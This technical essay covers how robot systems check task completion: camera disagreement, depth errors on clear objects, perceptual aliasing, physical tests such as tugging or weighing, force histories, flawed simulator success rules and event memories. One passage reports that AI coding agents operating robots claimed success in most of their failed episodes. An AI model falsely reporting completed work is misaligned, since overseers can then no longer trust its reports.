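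Averaging the scores from two cameras gives some protection against a bad choice of camera. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) ranked frames from real demonstrations by progress, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Either camera alone gave 0.844 to 0.849, and ranking by their averaged scores gave 0.869. In *Grounded World Model* (2026), averaging corrected a wrong choice of object caused by the weaker camera, but it did not consistently beat the better camera alone.

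Averaging across cameras seems a poor way to check whether a task is complete. If the side camera shows the object 5 cm behind the jaws, and the front view looks the same whether the object is behind the jaws or between them, the check should rely on the side camera. A prompt in *RoboWorld* (2026), a system that tests robot policies in generated video, tells the judge to score success from two fixed views and allows the wrist view only for spotting errors in the video, such as a vanishing object.

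### When the cameras disagree

To combine two views by geometry, the software needs each camera's position and direction, which engineers measure in a procedure called calibration. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a camera that points 2 degrees away from its recorded direction shifts the whole image by about 21 pixels. A sideways error of 20 mm in its position adds 12 pixels for an object 1 m away. If both errors shift the image the same way, the total of 33 pixels exceeds the 30 pixels that separated the two cup positions, so the check could place a cup inside the bin when it is outside. *SpatialVAM* (2026) uses random errors of this size to test how well a robot policy copes. A wrist camera's position also depends on the arm's joint readings, so an error in those has the same effect. Having every camera locate a fixed marker before the check would reveal a large error.

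Timing errors can look similar. If one camera's picture arrives 0.1 seconds late while the hand is moving at half a metre per second, the picture shows the hand 5 cm from its current position. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.0% of trials with normal images, 37.2% with an outdated external view and 10.9% with an outdated wrist view. It succeeded in 43.2% with the external view removed and 15.3% with the wrist view removed, so an outdated picture was slightly worse than none. A policy needs current pictures throughout the movement, but a completion check can wait until the arm has stopped and then take new pictures from every camera.

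Even when cameras are well calibrated and synchronized, software can identify different objects as the target in different views. Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, gave robots a few photographs of a particular belonging and asked them to handle it among look-alikes. Their software searched for the object separately in each of three camera views, and sometimes selected the right cup in one view and a similar cup in another. This accounted for 59.2% of failed episodes in simulation and 50.9% on a real robot, or about 23% and 16% of all episodes. The same error could affect a completion check, where one camera might locate the target over the bin's floor while another measures the height of a different cup. Lee and colleagues suggest making all views agree on one object before the robot acts. One way to check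 is to trace a ray from each of two cameras through the object selected in its view. If the rays miss each other by several centimetres and the calibration is sound, the software has probably selected different objects.

### Depth cameras and the surfaces they misread

A depth camera measures the distance to the first surface along each ray, so it can detect directly that a cup is 5 cm too far back. Some depth cameras compare images from two lenses a few centimetres apart, often while projecting a pattern of infrared dots to give plain surfaces texture. Others send out light and time its return. In a two-lens camera with lenses 5 cm apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, a matching error of one pixel changes the measured distance at 1 m by about 3 cm, so these cameras have to match the images to a fraction of a pixel.

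Both designs rely on light bouncing off the object's surface and returning to the sensor. Polished metal can reflect the light away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the depth image, or reflect another part of the scene, producing a false distance. Clear glass and plastic let much of the light through, so the camera may measure the distance to the table behind a glass or return no reading.

A check that uses a depth image to look for anything raised above a bin's floor may miss a clear cup. If the robot's task was to put the cup in the bin, the check then rejects a success. If the task was to empty the bin, it reports success while the cup is still inside. Software that fills holes in the depth image from neighbouring pixels makes this worse by replacing the missing cup with a smooth stretch of floor. The check should keep those pixels marked as unknown and use ordinary colour views to decide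 whether a cup is there.

Depth images can also cause errors. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gave models depth maps in which colours stood for distances and asked them about collisions between people and robots. Maps from several views helped models recognize the current situation but increased false alarms for every model.

### Moving the camera or turning the object

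A robot with a movable camera can also look again from another angle, which researchers call active viewing. In a completion check, the robot knows which positions it must tell apart, so it can calculate how far to move the camera. For the 5 cm difference to span at least 10 pixels, sin(θ) must be at least one third, which means swinging the camera about 20 degrees around the object, or 34 cm along an arc at a distance of 1 m. A wrist camera can often do that in one movement. A general-purpose model may choose the viewpoint less reliably. In *VERM*, GPT-4o sometimes proposed impossible viewpoints, such as a position under the table. Even with extra views, the target's position may remain imprecise, as it did in He's tests.

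*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested active viewing on a larger scale, with 35 simulated tasks in which the first image never contains enough information to act correctly. A two-armed humanoid robot stands at the centre of a half-circle table, which in some tasks has a second level 35 cm above the first. The policy receives images only from the head camera, which the robot aims by tilting its head up and down and turning its torso left and right. In 30 of the tasks the robot has to search for objects, and in the other five it has to handle something to learn what to do. In one of those five, it picks up a can, turns it to read the production date on the back, works out whether the can has expired and puts it in the matching area.

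The camera's focal length is about 333 pixels, so the 6 cm object from the earlier example would appear 20 pixels wide at 1 m. Moving it back 5 cm would narrow its image by only one pixel.

Li and colleagues trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task. Their best one succeeded in 63.0% of trials in scenes like those in training, and in 47.6% with new backgrounds, different lighting and more clutter. When they removed its control of the head and torso, success fell to 0.34% in the familiar scenes and 0.17% in the changed ones. This drop was to be expected, because they had designed the tasks so that a fixed view would fail. A version that stored no earlier images succeeded in 27.4% of trials in familiar scenes, partly because it could not track where it had already looked.

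In familiar scenes, the robot without viewpoint control never saw all the relevant objects in 96.3% of its failed trials. With it, that figure was 2.3%, but in 91.5% of the failures everything relevant was in the final image and the robot still chose or moved wrongly. The success rate on the five handling tasks was 31.6%, which was below the average. On a real robot, the same design averaged 55.6% success over eight tasks, compared with 23.8% for π0.5, which had no memory of earlier images.

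These tasks test whether a robot can find information before it acts, so they provide little evidence of how accurate a completion check would become with a movable camera. Turning the object is also less useful for a check than for a search. The robot can rotate a can in its hand to read the label before putting it down, but picking up a placed can to inspect it undoes the result, so the robot has to place it and check again.

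## Physical states that look the same

A second camera or a depth sensor helps only when the difference between success and failure is visible from somewhere. The latch that holds a plug sits inside the housing, so a latched plug and an unlatched one can look identical from every side. Similarly, a closed door may be locked or unlocked, and an opaque bottle may be full or empty. These are all cases of perceptual aliasing, in which different states look the same.

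The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a simulated robot that moved coloured blocks and could register the details of only two objects at a time. Its entire input was a string of 20 bits, and quite different arrangements of blocks could produce the same string.

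In a simpler task, the program had to move along a row of seven positions to reach a goal. The third and sixth positions looked the same to the program, so it learned a single value for both, which was too high for the third and too low for the sixth. At the fourth position, it then rated stepping back to the third above moving forward. Even when the program started with the best route, it drifted away and never settled on another.

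Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, defined aliasing as situations that immediate perception cannot tell apart but that require different responses. His example is a robot that sees only forward and has to decide whether to back up, which depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. *UniMem* (2026), a system that adds memory to robot policies, uses much the same definition. A completion check has only one response to choose, its verdict, so for a check aliasing means that two states s1 and s2 exist with

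G(s1) ≠ G(s2) and h(s1) = h(s2).

### The lowest error a check can reach

A check that reads only the observation o has to treat all attempts with the same o alike. Let P(o) be the fraction of attempts that produce o, and P(G | o) the fraction of those attempts in which the goal condition holds. If the check returns success for o, it is wrong in a fraction 1 − P(G | o) of them. If it returns failure, it is wrong in a fraction P(G | o). The better answer gives the smaller of these two numbers, and choosing at random gives something in between. Adding up over all observations gives

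error rate ≥ Σ P(o) · min(P(G | o), 1 − P(G | o)).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error.

Suppose 30% of a robot's attempts to insert a peg end in the same image, and the peg is seated in 60% of those. A model given only the image cannot distinguish these attempts, so its best choice is to report success for all of them. That is wrong for the 40% in which the peg is not seated, so the model is wrong on at least 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all attempts.

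The check can get its error rate down to 12% only by passing every attempt that ends in this image, and all of the resulting errors are false successes. Rejecting all of these attempts instead raises the error rate to 18%, but every error is then a rejected success. Rejecting is better if a false success does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a rejected success, which seems likely when the next step is to ship the product.

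If success and failure look the same in every image of a test set, a check based on those images either accepts them all or rejects them all, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Vision-language judges score close to that on contact-rich assembly, though this may be partly because they miss details that the images contain.

The bound depends on the robot as well as the camera. If a better policy seats 95% of the pegs in the ambiguous group, the bound falls to 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%, although the images are no clearer. To estimate the bound, a team needs the true outcome from another source. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a set of test boards for assembly robots, includes a cable board on which six of the eight connectors have LEDs that light up only when the electrical connection works. If the camera can see the LED, the LED also removes the aliasing.

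### Differences that are in the image but too small to use

Two real images almost always differ, if only because of pixel noise, but they can distinguish success from failure only if some of the difference depends on the goal condition. Suppose a plug is 1 mm short of being seated. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the gap spans 0.6 pixels for a camera 1 m away and 4 pixels for a wrist camera 15 cm away. If the software shrinks the wrist image from 640 to 224 pixels across before the model receives it, the gap shrinks to 1.4 pixels, and most of the visible difference is lost. If a latch is inside an opaque housing, even the original image doesn't show whether it has engaged.

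A team can find out which problem it has by showing people the images at full resolution, or by retraining the check on sharper images and more examples. If accuracy improves, the images contained the necessary information. If neither the people nor the model can do better than guessing, the check needs a different sensor or a physical test.

Many false reports of success occur even though evidence of the failure was available. *RUIBench* (2026) tested how well Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents built for programming, can operate robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%, though the failures were often visible. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failed episodes with such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A physical test might also catch some of these failures, but looking at the final scene properly would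 take less effort.

### Which pairs of states cause trouble

Two states can look different with one setup and the same with another. The middle column of the table gives the conditions under which a camera may be enough to tell them apart.

| Pair of states | When a camera may be enough | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Seated or nearly seated | The gap spans several pixels and nothing covers it | How far the part moves under a push |
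| Attached or merely touching | The fastening itself is visible | Whether the part stays on when pulled |
| Locked or closed | The latch or handle has a visible position | Whether the door or lid opens when pulled |
| Full or empty | The container is clear, or open and seen from above | Weight and response to vibration |
| One item or two stuck together | An edge of the second item shows | Weight and sometimes thickness |
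| Tight or loose | A loose screw sticks out or leaves a gap | The torque needed to turn it further |

Loose screws often look different from tight ones. *A Multi-Camera Vision-Based Approach for Fine-Grained Assembly Quality Control* (2025) trained a detector to inspect the tightness of screws and bolts from several angles. The detector reached a mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1, of 0.995. However, a screw whose head touches the surface but that needs another quarter turn would probably look the same as a tight one, unless someone had marked its final position.

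Items that stick together are harder to detect. *ARMBench* (2023), a dataset of warehouse picking, includes cases where the robot picked up more than one item. It leaves these cases out of its video data because the extra item was not visible from some viewpoints. In still images, a detector was worse at recognizing them than at recognizing damaged packages.

Transparent packaging makes physical states harder to tell apart. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, that had to take one clear accessory bag from a pile and put it in a box. In the last two test runs, 23% of the failed episodes involved several bags at once, because the policy did not distinguish the borders between them. People judged the outcomes, so the study gives no error rate for an automatic check. But a check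 that only looked for a bag in the box would also have passed a box with two.

Aliasing can also affect gripper readings. *Stow* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that pushes items into fabric shelves and checks whether it is still holding an item by comparing the gripper's position with the item's expected width. This works poorly for items 2 mm thick or less because the jaws flex, so the reading is nearly the same with or without the item. Soft items are also difficult for the robot's touch-based checks. In one case, a soft toy caught on the edge of the bin and slid down outside it, which was hard to sense.

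Of 100,000 attempts, 3,767 ended with an item on the floor. *Stow* attributes many of these drops to the robot failing to detect a problem and continuing when it should have stopped. Some had other causes, such as an elastic band on the shelf that flung the item back out, so the drop rate is not the error rate of the gripper check.

### What joint readings and images reveal in simulation

Bedi's simulated cube transfers and peg insertions also show how much of the evidence for a false success is in the joint readings and how much is in the image. In the transfer task, 47.6% of the flagged successes were false, and in the insertion task, 31.8% were. Bedi simulated ALOHA, a research robot with two arms, and shifted the object by up to 1.5 cm and 15 degrees in the transfer task and by up to 0.5 cm and 5 degrees in the insertion task.

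Bedi trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics on how fast the twelve arm joints had moved during the episode. The other used only the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels, all taken from the final camera image. Both were the same type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and Bedi tested them on 150 episodes per task that were not in the training data.

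| Task | Detector's input | False successes caught | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 99% |

The two detectors are practically tied on the transfer task, where one caught only one more false success than the other. On the insertion task, judging from the figures, the joint detector missed 17 of 48 false successes and the image detector missed 3. If someone used the detectors to clean a training set, about 17% of the insertion episodes that the joint detector kept would still be failures, compared with about 3% for the image detector.

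The seated and unseated pegs looked partly alike in the joint data, but hardly at all in the image. That is probably because the failures were large. In every one, the peg ended up away from the socket, and three crude numbers are enough to detect that. We can infer little from this about a peg that is in the socket but a millimetre short.

The joint detector would probably do worse on a real robot. Bedi added no sensor noise to the simulator. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, the average reading was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. That gap separated the groups fairly well because readings within each group varied so little. Noise in real joint sensors would hide the gap and turn a small difference into aliasing, so Bedi treats the joint detector's scores as upper bounds.

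The scripted controller also helped, because it steered towards the peg's true position, which a real robot would have to estimate. The arm's path therefore revealed how far Bedi had moved the peg, which was related to whether the insertion would work. A learned policy might leave different traces. Bedi also used only one random seed, so chance may have shifted the figures somewhat.

### An empty tube on Mars

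One well-documented case involves NASA's Perseverance rover, which had no learned policy. On August 6, 2021, it first tried to collect a piece of Martian rock. It followed a sequence that engineers had programmed: drill into the rock with a hollow bit, move the sample tube from the bit into the rover, measure the contents, then seal and store the tube. According to NASA (2021), the entire process is autonomous.

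In NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, the mission's chief engineer for sampling recounts that the first data to reach Earth looked good. The drill had reached its full depth of 7 cm, and a photo showed a hole ringed by cuttings. More data confirmed that the rover had sealed and stored the tube, and the team was elated. Then the volume measurement and another image arrived, showing that the tube was empty.

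The engineers reviewed the drill's data and found nothing unusual compared with more than 100 cores they had drilled on Earth. The rock had crumbled into powder and small fragments, which did not stay in the tube. Drilling a solid core and drilling a rock into powder could produce similar readings, so the data could not show which had happened. NASA's team searched the surroundings for a dropped core before concluding that there had never been one.

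A physical test revealed the failure. The rover pushed a probe into the tube, and the probe did not meet the resistance a sample would have caused. The probe can enter only an open tube, so the rover must have had this result before it sealed the tube, but the sequence continued. The rover carried 43 sample tubes and had used one without collecting any rock.

For the next attempt, the team added a pause after drilling. NASA's *The Next Steps for Sampling on Perseverance* explains that people on Earth would examine pictures of the tube while it was still in the bit, and only then let the rover process it. The two outcomes looked the same in the drill data but different in a picture taken from the right place. The timing mattered as much as the picture, because the team could still drill again at that point. In NASA's *Roubion*, named after the rock, the mission's project scientist writes that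 the team had also missed earlier signs that the rock was weak, including its rusty colour and the fragments lying around it.

### Choosing a physical test

A physical test is a deliberate action whose result r differs between states that look alike. The check uses both o and r, and the better r separates the two states, the lower the minimum error. In the peg example, suppose a gentle tug leaves 98% of seated pegs in place but only 5% of unseated ones. Of 100 attempts, 30 produce the ambiguous image, 18 with a seated peg and 12 with an unseated one. If the check passes only the pegs that stay in place, it wrongly rejects 0.36 of these attempts on average and wrongly passes 0.6. The error from this image falls from 12% of all attempts to about 1%.

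A tug has to be strong enough to pull out a bad connection but too weak to pull out a good one. If an unlatched plug slides out at 8 N or less and a latched one holds up to 40 N, a tug of 15 N separates them. Some plugs have no latch and stay in by friction, so they may slide at nearly the same force whether or not they are fully in, which makes a tug of little use. *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) mentions pushing the cable, pulling it and pushing it again as a possible extra test after a robot has mated a connector. The last push makes sense because the pull may have loosened a good connection. Pulling on the cable can also strain the wires where they enter the plug.

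Pushing on a part tests whether it can go any further, and may finish the insertion if it can. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a vision-language model inserts 15 types of connector under one set of instructions. It stays within soft force limits of 10 N while searching for the opening and 20 N while aligning most plugs. As a last step, it grips the connector again from behind and pushes it in if the plug does not look fully inserted. Because the model decides by eye whether to push, it could miss a gap too small for the cameras to show and skip the push that would have closed it. Pushing every time would avoid this, but could bend pins or crack a brittle part.

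A robot assembling snap-fit parts can check for the snap itself. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) compared sensors on parts ranging from pen caps to eyewear lenses, which are easy to damage by pushing too far. Detectors using the effort in the arm's joints reached an F1 score of 0.86, and those using force along the direction of the push reached 0.87. (F1 combines the share of snaps detected with the share of detections that are real, and 1 is perfect.) Detectors using touch or sound found fewer snaps. The researchers cut the recordings by hand so that each window contained a whole snap. A detector that has to find the moment of the snap on its own may do worse.

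A robot can distinguish a full container from an empty one by lifting it. In *VLA-Touch* (2025), a robot lifts a cup slightly and measures the sideways force on its fingertip sensor. The language model that plans the task receives two reference values, about 0.55 for an empty cup and 1.1 for a full one. In one example in the paper, the reading was 0.66 and the model treated the cup as not empty, although 0.66 is much closer to the empty-cup value. The test can also give unclear results, so it needs a rule for readings between the two values. Lifting can also spill the contents or disturb an object that the robot had placed correctly.

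Weighing catches double picks that a camera misses. One team at the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, a warehouse-picking contest, had lost track of its items the year before because its robot sometimes grasped a different object from the one it had identified. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes the team's remedy, a scale under the container that measured the weight each pick removed. The robot accepted an item if the weight was within 5 g or 10% of the expected value, and otherwise dropped it and tried again. Two copies of the same item fail this test unless each weighs less than 5 g. However, a 40 g item stuck to a 500 g item passes, because the tolerance for the heavier item is 50 g. Weighing added little risk because the scale was already under the container.

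Shaking can reveal loose parts or a lid that has not locked, but it can also spill a drink or loosen a good joint. Vibration is a gentler option for closed containers. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) played two-second sounds at containers from a loudspeaker, recorded how three points on each surface vibrated, and estimated the liquid level without contact. A model trained on several containers of one kind, such as five Coke cans, could also estimate the level in a new one of the same kind.

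*Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of how robots gather information, warns that touching an object may damage it, leave it harder to see, cause an irreversible change, or interfere with later steps. It recommends physical interaction when moving the camera cannot safely provide the evidence and the information is worth the disturbance. A completion check must also describe the state after the test, so the robot should confirm that the tug or shake did not undo the result.

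### When force readings are ambiguous too

A robot that inserts a plug is already pushing, so it can collect force evidence without a separate test. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) shows how the force on a robot's wrist changes during an insertion. The force is zero during the approach, rises when the plug touches the socket and the robot searches for the opening, drops to almost zero as the plug slides in, and rises sharply when it seats. In one attempt, the policy stopped short and the last rise was missing. In another, the plug pressed against the rim, and the force climbed and stayed high.

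A seated plug and one stuck against the socket panel can both resist strongly, so a high force doesn't prove that the plug is seated. The same ambiguity affects *CoTacWAM* (2026), a model that combines vision and touch, when it has to confirm that an attempt has failed. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of force and motion, and confirms a failure only if its score stays above a threshold for some time.

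Parés-Morlans and colleagues gave their policy both the current force and a two-second force history. In 40 trials per task on a real arm, the policy pushed a button until the button locked in 75% of trials and inserted a key in 60%. The same policy without the force input, but with their other change to the training, succeeded in 57.5% and 37.5%. The key's lock was completely out of the cameras' view, so force was the main evidence of whether the key had reached the end.

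In *HIRE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) go further by keeping the force history available after contact ends. They define visual interaction-state aliasing as two moments in the same task that look similar but require different actions because of what physically happened before. In one of their tasks, the robot has to pick up a transparent object. The depth camera misjudges the object's height, so the gripper touches down lightly to find the right height. Shortly before and shortly after this touch, the gripper hovers near the surface, the images are almost identical, and the current force is zero. Before the touch the robot should continue down, and after it the robot should back off and grasp.

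HIRE's force sensor measures three forces and three torques 100 times a second. The software cuts this to 25 samples a second by keeping the one with the largest force in each interval, so that averaging does not hide a brief touch. A network compresses the whole sequence into eight vectors, which the policy receives along with the images and the instruction. The policy chooses actions five times a second. During contact, a faster controller takes over at 50 steps a second and corrects small sideways errors.

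Li and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each of three tasks with a real robot arm. The table shows how many runs completed all stages. The policy π0.5 works from images without force data. The middle column gives the best result among the seven methods they compared with HIRE.

| Task | π0.5 | Best other method | HIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a transparent object | 6 | 20 | 28 |
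| Plug in and unplug an electric-vehicle connector | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Operate a quarter-turn latch | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Adding only the current force reading to π0.5 barely helped, with 7, 0 and 4 complete runs. With some of the other methods, the robot withdrew before the connector was in, or kept turning a latch that had already reached its stop.

HIRE's lead comes partly from the faster controller, so the table does not show how much the force history contributed. Li and colleagues tested this separately by taking moments that looked alike and counting how often the slower part of the system chose the right next step. Images with the current force did about as well as images alone. Accuracy rose substantially on all three tasks when the force history was added in its correct order, and dropped markedly when the same history was put in random order. The order matters for the same reason as in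 the plug insertion, where a rise, a drop and a second rise mean something different from one long rise.

The direction of the force also helped. When the latch reached its stop, the force peaked mainly along the direction of rotation. When it jammed on an obstruction, the peak was just as noticeable but pointed mainly towards or away from the pivot, so a check that used only the strength of the force could confuse the two.

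HIRE has no separate completion check. Its next action is the only sign of whether it treats a step as finished, so the study gives no false-success rate. A completion check could use the same force record, though, and for a latch or connector that would probably help more than adding another camera. The record covers only the forces the robot itself sensed. If the software restarts halfway through, or if someone knocks the plug after the robot lets go, the record is no longer enough to tell whether the plug is connected, and the robot has to test it again.

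## Finished and unfinished tasks that leave the same scene

A tug can show whether a plug is latched because latching makes a physical difference, even if it isn't visible on camera. Some tasks leave nothing to test afterwards. If a robot has to shake a bottle and put it back, the bottle ends up in the same place whether or not the robot shook it. Pressing a button that springs back after each press, wiping a table that already looked clean, and inspecting a can before returning it to its shelf also leave the scene looking the same.

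In earlier sections, the goal condition G depended on the physical state at one moment. Here it depends on the whole sequence of states s0, s1, ..., sT, where T is the moment of the check. Two attempts can end in the same state sT even though G is 1 for one and 0 for the other. A check that starts observing at T gives the same result for both, even with a better camera or a physical test.

If the check for the bottle task tests whether the bottle is standing on the table and the gripper is empty, an attempt in which nothing happened will pass, because both conditions hold before the robot moves. Comparing pictures from the start and end doesn't help either, because they are also identical after a perfect attempt. In most placement tasks, the same comparison would show that the robot had done nothing.

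Some of these tasks do leave a trace, such as foam in the bottle or dirt on the sponge, and a check should use it. But a trace rarely shows how many times the robot has done the action. Coffee, for example, looks much the same after two stirs as after three.

### A shaking task with no test for shaking

A simulator has access to every state in an episode, so its success rules could check for past events, but many check only the current state. Song and colleagues found that the rule for the "shake bottle" task returns success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table. The benchmark ends the episode at the first success, so a robot that only lifts the bottle gets full credit.

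Developers usually test a rule on a scripted expert that performs the task as intended. An expert that shakes the bottle passes whether or not the rule checks for shaking, so a missing check goes unnoticed. To find such errors, Song and colleagues built SimAudit and ran it on 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model separately describes what the instruction requires and what the rule's code accepts. Where the two descriptions differ, it proposes up to four situations per task that the rule is likely to misjudge. It then writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator, using the robot's normal motions where possible, and records the unmodified rule's verdict. Finally, a vision-language model that is not given the code judges from pictures whether the robot has followed the instruction.

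The language model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the rule gave the predicted verdict. The review rejected about two thirds of these, often because the situation could arise only if the program teleported an object into place. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with the 61 defects mentioned earlier, spread over 49 tasks. Two people checked all 61 and agreed with every one. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. The audit may still have missed some defects, because the model proposed at most four situations per task.

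| Cause | Defects | Example | Would a record of past events help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | Lifting the bottle counts as shaking it | Yes for shaking; no for an untested orientation |
| Indirect signal | 16 | A command to open the gripper counts as a release | No |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The rule rejects a digit 8 that has made a half turn | No |
| Region too large | 10 | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | No |
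| Verdict too early | 3 | A stack passes while it is toppling | No, the check has to wait |

The audit has no separate category for missing history, so the total of 61 is little help in estimating how often rules fail because they don't account for earlier events. The shaking task is the clearest case of this among the errors the audit describes.

A bell looks the same before and after a press, so the success rule has to detect the press as it happens. The rules for a bell, an alarm clock and a stapler check for contact at the right time, but the simulator can register contact while the gripper is up to 2 cm away, and the rules count that as a press. When Song and colleagues rescored five policies on RoboTwin 2.0, presses without contact accounted for 92 of the 175 false successes they corrected, and missing conditions accounted for 18.

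Correcting the rules lowered scores on two benchmarks and raised them on the third. On RoboTwin 2.0, all five policies lost between 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points. On RoboCasa365, four policies lost between 1.5 and 3.8 points and two stayed the same. On RoboDojo, where the old rules had mostly rejected good work, all six policies gained between 0.9 and 9.1 points. VPP gained the most, rising from 30.0% to 39.1%, just behind the leading policy's 40.0%. For RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the rescoring covered only tasks with known defects, so scores on the full benchmarks would probably change less.

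### Policies that see only the present

Researchers have studied the same problem more in policies, which have to choose the next movement when the current picture fits several stages of a task. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HIDE, a set of 15 simulated tasks in three groups. In the repetition tasks, the robot has to repeat an action a set number of times, such as pressing a button up to five times. The recall tasks depend on something it saw earlier, such as which drawer was open at the start. In the progress tasks, it has to track which steps it has completed, for example while searching a cabinet drawer by drawer.

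The table compares three related policies, each tested on 25 episodes per task. SAM2Act has no memory, and SAM2Act+ adds a bank of stored visual features. SEEK, the researchers' own policy, combines recent history, one older moment and a stage counter.

| Policy | Repetition | Recall | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2Act | 41.6% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| SAM2Act+ | 46.4% | 46.4% | 60.8% |
| SEEK | 61.6% | 59.2% | 68.0% |

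A short memory did not help with counting. SEEK succeeded in 46.4% of the repetition episodes with no memory entries, 44.2% with the two most recent entries and 61.6% with six. Factors other than memory also mattered, since GR00T N1.7, which has no memory module, scored 49.6% on recall and beat SAM2Act+.

In *Memory VAM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy called MemoryVAM on real robots, with and without its memory of the episode. One task was to pick up a toy and put it down one, three or five times. With memory, the robot succeeded in 95%, 100% and 40% of trials, respectively. Without memory, it never succeeded, even when a single pickup was enough, perhaps because it did not stop afterwards. Two other tasks were to return an object to its original position (80% with memory, 0% without) and to find a toy under one of several cups that might have swapped places (75% with memory,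 5% without).

*IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks with look-alike moments. In one task, the robot takes bread from a plate, cooks it in a skillet and puts it back on the plate. A picture of the bread in the gripper could come from the trip to the skillet or the trip back. For each picture from such moments across the benchmark, the researchers found the five most similar pictures, and 49.7% of these matches called for a different next step. A policy that received only the current picture succeeded in 9.0% of trials, while the IntentVLA policy, which also received the last 16 frames, succeeded in 45.8%. Those frames cover only about half a second, so they can show which way the bread is moving but not whether it was in the skillet a minute ago.

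All these success rates measure whether a policy chose the right actions, not whether completion was reported correctly. A completion check faces the same basic limit, because stopping is one of the actions a policy chooses. If a picture doesn't show whether to press again or stop, it also doesn't show whether the task is done. The percentages don't apply to checks, though, because a policy can count the presses correctly and still miss the button, while a check only has to decide whether the task is done and can review a recording afterwards.

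A task that requires memory to carry out may still be easy to check. In HIDE's drawer search, a final picture of the item outside the drawer is enough. But five of the 15 success rules include an event that the final scene need not show: pressing a button, changing a channel, weighing a pepper, lighting a bulb, and closing and reopening a drawer. In the close-and-reopen task, the same drawer is open at the start and at the end, so a check of the last frame would pass a robot that never moved.

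Two of these studies come closer to testing completion. In the real-robot version of HIDE's button task, the robot also had to stop without an extra press. SEEK did this in 76% of 25 trials, SAM2Act+ in 32% and π0.5 in none.

MemoryVAM has a separate output that estimates whether the task is complete and can end the attempt. The third placement looks nearly the same whether the task requires three placements or five, but the output rose above 0.9 in the three-placement task and stayed below 0.2 in the other. In simulated tasks, it crossed 0.9 an average of 15 frames from the true end with three repetitions and 51 with five. Jiang and colleagues trained this output to recognize the last ten frames of demonstrations, which presumably all succeeded, so its timing error doesn't show how often it would report completion after a failed attempt.

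### Writing down events as they occur

Since the final scene does not show whether the task was finished, the robot has to keep a record as it works. *UniMem* describes a policy that does this. The developers first define a list of events, such as "scooped beans" and "poured beans", plus a null option for when nothing notable happens. About ten times a second, a small classifier inside the policy chooses the most likely option. If it chooses an event, the software adds the event's name to the policy's text input and stores the current images from the wrist and external cameras as key frames. The policy and the classifier both receive the updated record, so they can tell the third pour from the first. The text keeps growing, but the system keeps only the three most recent past key frames.

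In one task, a real robot had to put three scoops of beans into a bowl and return the spoon. It succeeded in 93% of 15 trials with both text and key frames in memory, 27% with text alone and 20% with key frames alone. With no memory, it never stopped scooping. With text alone, it often started the next scoop before recording the last pour, so its count was too low. With key frames alone, it had too few pictures to cover every scoop and pour.

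In another task, the robot removed a bottle from a table and had to wipe the spot where it had stood. It succeeded in 80% of trials with both key frames and text, 47% with key frames alone and none with text alone, because the text did not include the bottle's position. If the table already looked clean, a completion check would also need an image of where the bottle had stood, along with evidence of where the sponge went.

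A completion check could use the record by requiring exactly three "poured beans" entries. *UniMem* did not test this, and people judged success in its experiments. An entry may describe only a movement, not its result, because the training labels came from a script that detects patterns in the arm's motion, such as an upward tilt for a scoop. The arm can make the same movement when the spoon comes up empty. Developers would need to train the classifier on failed scoops too, or test the result separately, for example by weighing the bowl.

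*UniMem* also points out that a wrong entry stays in the record for the rest of the attempt, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Suppose the classifier wrongly chooses an event at one in 1,000 moments when nothing has happened, and these errors are independent. It makes 600 choices a minute, so the chance of at least one wrong entry in a minute is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%.

If the wrong entry is "poured beans", the robot may skip a pour because the record already includes it. The check then finds three entries and returns success with only two scoops in the bowl, so the same mistake causes the failure and hides it. If the record instead omits a real pour, the robot pours a fourth time and the record again shows three. When the goal is an exact number, either mistake can end in a false success.

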